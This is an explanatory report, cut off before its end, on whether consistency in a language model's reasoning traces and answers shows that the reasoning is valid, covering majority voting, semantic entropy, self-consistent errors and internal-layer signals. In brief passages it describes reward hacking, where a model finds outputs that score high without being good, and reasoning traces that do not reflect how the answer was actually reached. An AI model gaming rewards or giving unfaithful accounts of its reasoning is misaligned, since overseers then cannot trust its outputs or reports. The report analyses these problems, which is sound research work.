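# Does consistency in a language model's reasoning show that the reasoning is valid?

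## What is claimed for consistent reasoning, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a problem in mathematics or logic. These steps are the model's reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the trace from the query (everything the model receives, including any documents) and the answer.

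A single pass through a typical network performs a fixed amount of computation, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, and a hard search may need more. A model that writes out its steps can read back a partial result and continue from there, so the amount of computation can grow with the problem.

Researchers often measure how consistent a model's traces and answers are with one another. Many such measures are cheap, because nobody has to supply the right answer. Some researchers go further and train models to be more consistent. The case for doing so is a chain of three links:

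1. Measures of consistency track the validity of the reasoning.
2. Rewarding consistency in training therefore produces valid reasoning.
3. Such reasoning is easier to interpret and more robust, meaning that the model keeps its answers right when someone rewords or perturbs the question.

People who assert these links mean several different things by "consistency", and often by "valid" too. A small arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish the terms.

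### One problem, four traces

Pens cost 4 pounds for 3. What do 12 pens cost? The right answer is 16 pounds. Here are four traces that a model might write:

- Trace A: "12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 4 pounds. 4 × 4 = 16."
- Trace B: "Each pen costs 4 pounds. 12 × 4 = 48."
- Trace C: "12 + 4 = 16."
- Trace D: the same words as A, except that the network had already fixed on 16 before it produced the first of them.

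*Correctness* is the match between the final answer and the true one, whatever the trace says. By that standard only B fails.

*Logical validity* requires each step to follow from the premises and the earlier steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. In its example, all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are false, but the conclusion follows from them. Trace B is also valid, because 12 pens would cost 48 pounds if each cost 4. *Soundness* also requires the premises to be true, which for a model's trace includes reading the question correctly. Trace B does not meet this requirement.

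Trace C has the opposite fault. Adding a number of pens to a number of pounds doesn't give a price, and the total is right only because 12 + 4 happens to equal 4 × 4. For 6 pens the same method gives 10, but the right answer is 8. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, which argues that John Paul II must be a pope because all popes live at the Vatican and so does he. An argument of the same form would conclude that the Earth is a basketball because all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

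*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A and D have identical text, so reading can't distinguish them. Testing faithfulness therefore requires changing something and observing the effect on the answer.

| Trace | Valid? | Sound? | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 groups × 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: misreads the price | yes | no | no | the text cannot settle it |
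| C: 12 + 4 | no | no | yes | the text cannot settle it |
| D: A's words, answer fixed beforehand | yes | yes | yes | no |

The table omits consistency because it is a relation among several things, not a property of a single answer. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different traces on different runs. *Self-consistency* is agreement among the final answers of those traces. If the model misreads the price and writes trace B on all twenty runs, its self-consistency is 20 out of 20. Every step follows from the misreading and no line contradicts another, but the answer is 32 pounds too high, an outcome called a *self-consistent error*.

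Agreement and validity also differ in other mixtures of traces. Ten copies of A and ten of C all give 16, though half of the traces are invalid. If the ten copies of C are replaced with ten of B, every trace is valid but the answers split evenly. The definitions therefore don't tie agreement to validity. Whether the two go together in practice depends on how models tend to err, which only experiments can establish.

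Agreement among answers is also just one kind of consistency. *Layer agreement* is the share of a network's intermediate layers whose decoded answer matches the final one. *Trace coherence* is the absence of detectable local errors or contradictions in the steps of one trace. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general formula for training on such quantities, which asks the model to minimise

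E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ].

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of phrasing it or two random samplings, f selects what to compare (the outputs or some internal state), and d measures how much the two differ. The choice of τ₁, τ₂, f and d determines which kind of agreement the training enforces, but the formula has no term for the right answer.

### How training rewards an answer

Reinforcement learning is training by trial. The model produces an output, a reward scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With a *verifiable reward*, a program or a reference answer settles the score. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, write it as

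R(y) = a · R_ans(y) + R_fmt(y),

where R_ans is 1 if the final answer in the output y matches the reference and 0 if it does not, R_fmt is a reward for a well-formed layout, and a is a weight. The usual abbreviation for training on such rewards is RLVR. A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several traces for one question and judges each against the rest of the group.

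Suppose the group consists of traces A to D. Their answer rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.75. A, C and D are each 0.25 above the average, and B is 0.75 below it. The update therefore favours "12 + 4 = 16" as much as the proper derivation. It also makes B's correct multiplication less likely, along with its misreading. More generally, according to *FaithRL* (2026), rewarding only the answer reinforces erroneous steps that lead to right answers by coincidence and penalises valid partial derivations. The method uses one number to adjust every token in the trace, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as its main problem. The same book calls chain-of-thought text "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning".

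Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for correct answers does little to improve the text around them. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared three versions of models that handle images and text, and scored how well each version's rationale agreed with its own decision. Training on rationales that a teacher model had written to fit the true label gave the best score, about 9 percentage points above the version without such training. The answer reward gave a gain of roughly 2 points over that same version. These scores measure whether the rationale matches the decision, not whether the steps in between are valid.

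A right answer also doesn't show whether the trace went wrong along the way. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) models a trace as a path through good and bad states, and computes the probability of a correct outcome by summing over every path that ends in the good state, including paths that go wrong and recover.

When no program can check an output, developers train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict the score a person would give. Its predictions are imperfect, and a model under training can find outputs that score high without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a trace. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a number. Its training data can be labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, or estimates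 of the chance that a step leads to the right final answer. Trace C would do badly on the correctness labels but well on the estimates.

### Who asserts what

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the plainest claim that consistency tracks good reasoning. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, they write that "correct responses often exhibit consistent trajectory patterns". They stopped each reasoning trace at intermediate points and measured the probability the model assigned to that trace's final answer, compared with rival answers from other traces for the same question. They define consistency as the share of those points at which the trace's own answer is the most probable. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of questions on general subjects, correct traces converged on their answer early and stayed with it, while incorrect traces fluctuated and converged late.

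That regularity is real, but it concerns the correctness of answers, because Zhang and colleagues sorted traces by their final answers. A trace like C would therefore count as good. They also focused on questions to which the model gave more than one answer, because unanimous answers provide little training signal. Their analysis therefore excludes a case in which the model writes trace B twenty times. They point out a weakness in simpler schemes, which is that a model that outputs "0" for every mathematics problem always matches the majority vote among its own samples.

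*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) moves from measuring consistency to rewarding it, in order to "penalize incoherent or spurious reasoning patterns". The paper explicitly assumes that each question has exactly one correct line of reasoning, which always leads to the correct answer, and that incorrect reasoning leads to several different answers. The method therefore gives a higher reward when there are fewer distinct answers. A consistent misreading produces the same answer each time, so trace B would earn the full consistency reward. B would not earn the method's separate reward for accuracy, but a model that reliably added 12 and 4 would earn both.

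Other designs reward coherence as a judge perceives it. In *Judge Before Answer* (2025), a language model reads the trace and scores its logical coherence, its relevance and its support for the answer. The paper's reason is that answer rewards cannot secure "the logical integrity of the reasoning process itself". *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) adds four scores, each between 0 and 1, for factual consistency, logical coherence, correct application of rules and validity of the conclusion. It calls the sum a "logical coherence reward" and describes it as a measure of "logical robustness". A trace that totals 3 might have an invalid conclusion or a false fact, and the total does not show which.

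Some researchers apply a stricter test, using formal provers, which are programs that check whether a conclusion follows by fixed rules. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) rewards each step that a prover accepts, so that the model can learn "verifiably correct reasoning behaviors". The method is so far limited to first-order logic. Because it rewards validity itself, its success would not show that rewarding consistency also works.

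*OmniSapiens* (2026), which presents a model for recognising social behaviour, makes the most direct claim about interpretability. It finds that the model's traces stay stable under repeated sampling and paraphrase, and says, "This consistency yields a more analyzable reasoning process, strengthening interpretability". Human raters found the traces at least as coherent as those of rival models in 88.3% of comparisons, but they were judging prose and would have rated traces A and D alike. *ReFIne* (2025) holds that a well-organised, coherent structure makes reasoning more interpretable. It measures this by whether the required sections appear in order (they did in over 99.7% of cases) and whether another language model rates the text as easier to follow. Trace D would score as well as trace A on these measures.

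Lee and colleagues link interpretability to robustness. They cut off a model's reasoning trace at between 30% and 90% of its length, have a second model continue it, and reward the first model if the second reaches the right answer. They write that this encourages reasoning that is "stable, interpretable, and genuinely generalizable". Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) express the broadest hope in *Position*. They want models to be consistent across related inputs, and think this could be a foundation for "more robust reasoning".

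### Why consistency is not validity, nor the reverse

In logic, two statements are consistent if some assignment of truth values makes both true. A statement is a logical consequence of others if no assignment makes the others true and that statement false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* discusses a pair that amounts to "P or Q" and "P and Q have the same truth value". Both statements are true when P and Q are both true, so they are consistent. But when P is true and Q is false, only the first statement is true, so the second is not a logical consequence of the first.

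*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) gives an example closer to what models write. Managers have access, and a model infers that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager. This inference commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The conclusion is consistent with those two premises but does not follow from them, because a person might have access for another reason. In the example, Alex has access as an engineer.

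A set of premises Γ entails a conclusion θ exactly when Γ together with *not*-θ is unsatisfiable, that is, when no interpretation makes all of them true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* notes. A check for contradictions instead tests whether Γ together with θ is satisfiable. In the pens problem, both "the pens are blue" and "the pens are not blue" pass that check. To establish validity, a checker has to show that the premises and the negation of the step cannot all be true together.

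Validity does not strictly guarantee consistency either. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, because no interpretation makes the premises all true, and so none makes them true and the conclusion false. Some logicians reject this rule because the conclusion may have nothing to do with the premises, and a small minority hold that some contradictions are true. A more ordinary example is proof by contradiction, in which we suppose a statement, derive both some ψ and *not*-ψ from it, and conclude that the statement is false. The proof depends on reaching a contradiction, so a checker that only looked for contradictory lines would mark it down.

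Inconsistency can prove that a model's output contains a fault. Satisfiable premises cannot entail both a statement and its negation, so if a trace begins from a satisfiable question and asserts two contradictory lines, outside any supposition made for the sake of argument, at least one of those lines does not follow from the question. Similarly, if ten samples answer 16 and ten answer 48 to a question with one right answer, at least ten samples are wrong. Checking for consistency can therefore catch some errors, but finding no inconsistency does not show that the reasoning is valid.

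### Four criteria for a trace

Much of the literature does not keep these notions apart, which is the complaint from which Lee and Hockenmaier start. Their survey sorts the criteria for judging traces into four:

- **Groundedness**: the step is true to the query. "Each pen costs 4 pounds" is ungrounded.
- **Validity**: the step contains no errors of inference or calculation. "12 + 4 = 16", offered as a price, is invalid although the sum is right.
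- **Coherence**: the earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nobody has said where the 42 came from.
- **Utility**: the step helps to reach the correct answer. "12 is an even number" is true and useless here.

Their coherence is narrower than trace coherence as defined above, and a trace can lack it and still be valid. Without the line about groups, trace A would introduce "4 × 4 = 16" without explanation, though a reader could still deduce it from the question. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste, and the survey reports that two annotation projects disagreed over whether the same trivial steps were necessary.

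The survey reports a strict and a loose definition of validity. Some researchers count a step as valid if the earlier steps entail it. Others require only that it "at least does not contradict them", which is a test of consistency, and the inference about Alex and the managers could pass it. The survey also finds that evaluators good at judging validity tend to be good at judging coherence, but its proxy for validity in that comparison is a test of whether two steps contradict each other. "Faithfulness" also has two senses. It more commonly means agreement with the query and the previous steps, but it can also mean accuracy about the model's internal process. *FaithRL* uses the word for steps that the evidence supports. This report uses it only for accuracy about the model's internal process.

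On hard problems, models often reach correct answers through invalid traces. The survey cites ProcessBench, a collection of traces in which human annotators marked the errors. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the traces with correct answers were invalid. That figure dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. In newer, longer traces, a model may make a mistake, notice it and abandon that line of reasoning. A step-by-step score penalises the mistake even if every step the answer depends on is valid.

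Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to report both faithfulness and validity, but hold that validity "most directly supports claims about reasoning ability rather than explanation quality". They argue that the answer to most problems can be reached in many ways, so scoring answers does not distinguish a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. Measuring faithfulness does not solve this problem, because a trace may show exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. If a model actually reached 16 by adding 12 and 4, trace C would be a faithful record of bad reasoning. They also warn that in debugging, teaching or work with software tools, one bad intermediate step can do damage even when the final answer is right.

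They define a valid trace as one whose steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Under this definition, consistency is necessary for validity but not sufficient. They prefer to check traces mechanically, for example by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying the model's tool calls. When no mechanical check is available, they accept a judge who works from a rubric, but ask researchers to treat the verdict as weaker evidence.

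## Does agreement among a model's answers show that they are right?

The simplest way to use consistency is to put the same question to a model several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method, which has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning.
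2. Sample several traces for the question.
3. Ignore the traces and return the answer that the largest number of them reach.

If m samples end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. Some researchers also use the majority vote as a training reward.

Wang and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2-20B gained only 3.2 points. Accuracy was higher where more of the samples agreed, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low model confidence.

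They hypothesize that a hard problem usually has several correct ways to reach its one right answer, while faulty lines of reasoning are less likely to end at the same wrong answer. If this is right, voting works to the extent that the wrong answers differ from one another.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A five-vote majority is right when at least three samples are, which has probability

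10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives a 32% chance that the majority is right. Voting magnifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong, and with 101 votes the two figures become about 98% and 2%.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it has a 40% chance per sample and five different errors have 12% each, it wins easily. But if one error has 45% and the remaining 15% is scattered among others, that error gets more votes than the right answer about 69% of the time with 100 samples, and more than 95% of the time with 1,000.

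Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) give a real case with almost these proportions in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*. They sampled 99 answers from a model asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*. The model answered "Stephen King" 47 times and the correct "Dean Koontz" 42 times.

Taking more samples does not fix this, because a vote estimates the model's most probable answer and not the true one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, work out how many samples it takes to identify that most probable answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the two leading answers and ε is the acceptable risk of naming the wrong leader, their stopping rule needs roughly

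N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

samples. For a risk of 5%, that is about 40 samples when the right answer has 40% and its nearest rival 12%. When an error has 45% and the right answer 40%, it is about 2,000, and the result is a statistical guarantee that the model's favourite answer is the wrong one.

Calling separate runs of a model on one question "independent" can mislead, because every run uses the same trained weights and the same wording of the question. Each run does use fresh random numbers, and none of them uses another's output. But if the model learned a misconception from its training data, or tends to misread a certain phrase, the same wrong answer becomes more likely on every run.

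This is why you can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every two-answer question, a majority vote over five samples raises its accuracy to 68%. A model that always gets the same six questions in ten right and the other four wrong is also right in 60% of samples, but voting leaves its accuracy at 60%, and its votes are unanimous whether it is right or wrong. Real models fall somewhere between these two.

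### Agreement in meaning

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sampling ten answers and asking a language model which of them entail each other. Answers that do so in both directions go into one cluster. The semantic entropy of question x is then

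SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x),

where the sum runs over the clusters c and P(c|x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in cluster c. For a model that does not reveal its probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster works about as well. Ten answers in one cluster give an entropy of 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. High entropy is the warning sign.

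Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy by calculating its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over the exact wording. So disagreement in meaning picked out many errors in the models of that time, such as Llama 2.

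The method is designed to detect only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes another. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors learned from bad data. Twenty copies of trace B, each giving 48 pounds for the pens, would form one cluster with an entropy of 0.

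### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then drew 15 random samples for the same question. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

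Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. This alone doesn't show that a larger model's unanimous answers are less reliable, because reliability also depends on how many unanimous answers are right, and larger models may give more of those.

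Tan and colleagues then tested several kinds of error detector on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two datasets. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from a network's internal activations.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
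| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on the model and on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The very poor result in the first row follows partly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These are errors on which the samples agree, so their entropy is at or near the minimum. Hardly any right answer can have lower entropy, so the detector can do little better than guess. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't determine how a model rates its own answer or what a probe finds in its activations. Those detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the probes remained well above chance.

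### Newer models

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran a larger audit on the GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers per question, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level four-option questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Agreement correlated with correctness in every condition, but weakly. The rank correlation between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. This difference is to be expected, because samples are much more likely to match by chance with GPQA's four options than with AIME's thousand possible numbers. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement on GPQA came from a tendency to choose certain positions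 in the list.

GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement among its answers, but that agreement helped least in identifying correct ones. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA entries, yet the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its error rate over all the entries was 52%, so selecting for high agreement barely reduced errors. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when prompted to reason step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% among high-agreement answers.

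The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they had used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, at the same accuracy. An exploratory check of three newer Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence at the top of the range.

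GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is weak by the standards of late 2026, so the 48% figure should not be applied to current models. The mechanism seems likely to persist, though. When a model's repeated answers to nearly every question are almost unanimous, agreement does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ding suggests, without testing it, that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer faster than it improves the answer.

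### Asking a second model

When one model repeats a mistake, a different model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. To use this difference, they added a probe on a second model as it read the first model's answer. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they used different datasets.

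*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

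Much of the gap between these results may come from the format. Tan's questions were open, so two models could be wrong in many different ways. A legal exam offers only a few options, some written to attract mistakes. The 9.6% figure also comes from a single pair of models and counts only errors on which each model's answers were unanimous.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second opinion is worth. Two models judge a set of false claims and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

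p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.5% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for the text outputs of 15 open-weight models, both are wrong on 2.1%. A second opinion still helps, but joint errors are about four times as common as they would be if the models' errors were independent.

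The formula also shows why a more accurate checker can help more than a more different one. Using probes, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate rose slightly. Tan's comparison of second models had a similar result. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a second model of 3 billion parameters from another family raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family raised it to 0.869. Size mattered more than family, so a good part of the gain probably comes from the second model's ability to judge answers rather than its independence.

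### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

A plain vote gives every reasoning trace the same weight. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) instead cut each trace off after 75% of its tokens, have the model write a new ending, and give the original answer extra weight if the new ending reaches it again.

When GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked on olympiad-level science problems, a right answer had a 66.0% chance of recurring, compared with 22.3% for a wrong one. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though the gap was only 7.4 points for one small model on the same science problems.

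The arithmetic is simple when there are just two possible answers. If the new ending changes the answer, both answers get the same partial weight and cancel out. What counts is how often each answer comes back. If π is the chance that a single sample is right, the right answer wins a large vote when

π r_C > (1 − π) r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

With the science figures, the threshold is about 25%, whereas a plain vote between two answers needs more than 50%, so this method can select the right answer even when it is in the minority. In practice, it typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levels off. It helped little where a single sample was already almost as good as a vote.

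Prefix consistency distinguished right from wrong answers to the same problem with an AUROC of between 0.54 and 0.80, and it beat the rival signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. But Iwase and colleagues could only calculate this for problems with at least one right and one wrong sample, so the test leaves out self-consistent errors, as did Zhang and colleagues' analysis of answers that settle early. The method can also be expected to miss these errors. Trace B, for example, misreads the price in its first sentence, so any ending written after that sentence repeats the mistake and arrives at 48 again. Wrong answers can recur even when the count isn't limited to self-consistent errors. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers.

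Marina and colleagues train a small ranking model instead. It combines an answer's share of the vote, its length, and measures of how similar the traces behind it are. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ranker did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. But it must be trained on labelled questions, and it can only choose among answers the model produced.

### Checking related questions

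Repeating a question tests whether the answer is stable. Asking different questions whose answers constrain one another is a harder test, and a useful one when nobody knows the truth yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied it to predictions of future events. Writing F(P) for the probability that a model gives to event P, two of their ten checks are:

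- **Negation**: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- **Conditional**: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For negation, the formula is

−2 ln( √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) F(not P)) ).

This is 0 when the two forecasts add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, and Paleka and colleagues set that as the threshold for failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs drawn from forecasting websites.

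They compared these violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.71 for the conditional check and −0.36 for negation.

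One plausible reason for the difference is that the negation check is easier to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes it. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The correlation of 0.92 does not show that a consistent forecast is more accurate than an inconsistent one from the same model. It compares a limited set of forecasters from 2024, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Consistency here seems to be more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o mini to satisfy a check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved.

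Gorbett and colleagues use a similar check on pairs of models. They ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, the check reveals a shared error without an answer key. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The check could expose between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text outputs. For the rest, both models also rejected the corresponding true claim.

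### From answers to steps

Agreement among a model's answers is evidence that they are right, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured. A developer can label a sample of questions with the correct answers and check how often high-agreement answers are right for a given model and type of question. On GPQA, that rate would have been 52% for GPT-4.1 and 72% for the mini model reasoning step by step. Without labels, voting shows only which answer the model gives most often.

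Voting doesn't test the reasoning steps directly, because its formula includes the answers aᵢ but not the traces. When Wang and colleagues asked a model whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany, it correctly answered no, but they noticed that one of its traces relied on population figures that were not exactly correct.

Prefix consistency uses part of the trace, but only to see which answer follows from it. Asking related questions comes closer to testing the method. Since 12 pens must cost twice as much as 6, trace C's answers of 16 and 10 pounds reveal its faulty method, if the model uses that method both times. Trace B's misreading passes this check because it gives 48 and 24 pounds. Asking for the price of 3 pens would reveal the misreading, since the model would answer 12 pounds when the price given in the question is 4, but someone has to think to ask.

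## Can signals inside the network tell valid reasoning from invalid?

The checks described so far compare a model's written outputs. Anyone with a model's weights can also record what the network computes while it generates or processes text. A language model is a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and every layer revises that list. Several groups have searched these computations for a signal that separates valid reasoning from invalid.

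### Layer agreement

A model normally decodes its next token from the last layer only. The *logit lens* applies the same decoding step to an earlier layer, which gives the token the network would have produced if it had stopped there. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used it to define layer agreement, under the name "internal consistency". For a network with L layers, the formula is

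1/(L − 1) × Σ 1(ŷ_ℓ = ŷ_L),

where ŷ_ℓ is the answer decoded from layer ℓ and the sum runs over every layer except the last. If 24 of the 31 earlier layers in a 32-layer model give the final answer, layer agreement is about 0.77.

Xie and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 and Mistral models with true-or-false questions, so that each answer was a single token. One set tested reading comprehension, one asked which side of a coin faced up after a series of flips, and two required chains of three deductions. On average, layer agreement was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In one deduction problem, Polly is a "jompus" and the question is whether Polly is amenable. A trace that used only the stated rules scored 0.875 for layer agreement. Another trace included a made-up rule, that jompuses are impuses, reached the wrong answer and scored 0.656.

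They then sampled 40 traces per question and weighted each trace's vote by its layer agreement. They report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, but those figures match the gain over a single answer with no voting. The table shows average accuracy over the four tasks, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Single answer | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
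| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.6 |

The weighting improved on an ordinary vote by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. Also learning a separate weight for each layer from labelled examples brought the gain to between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

Even a large gain would be evidence only about the answers, not the reasoning steps, because layer agreement is computed at the token that states the answer, by counting how many layers agree on it. If a model writes trace C and most of its layers decode 16, layer agreement is high despite the invalid step. Layer agreement is another estimate of the model's confidence in its answer, and Xie and colleagues present it that way.

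Writing out steps made the models more accurate but lowered their layer agreement. Xie and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the middle layers attend most to the question and the steps, while the later layers, which largely determine the output, may not use everything the middle layers have extracted. A model could raise its layer agreement by skipping the reasoning, so the measure is only useful for comparing traces produced in the same way.

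### Attention as a graph

A network's *attention weights* determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) treats these weights as links between tokens and looks for a difference between the links that valid and invalid proofs produce. The method needs no trained classifier, only a threshold on one number, and about 50 labelled examples are enough to set it.

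For each layer, Noël averages the weights over the layer's attention heads (its parallel sets of weights) and ignores their direction, so that every pair of tokens i and j has one link of strength wᵢⱼ. If each hidden state were a single number xᵢ, the amount by which linked tokens differ would be

Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

summed over all pairs. This is small when strongly linked tokens have similar values. The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix that encodes the same sum. It has each token's total link strength to the others on its diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values across the tokens, ordered from those that barely change between linked tokens (low frequency) to those that change sharply (high frequency). Two of Noël's measures come up repeatedly:

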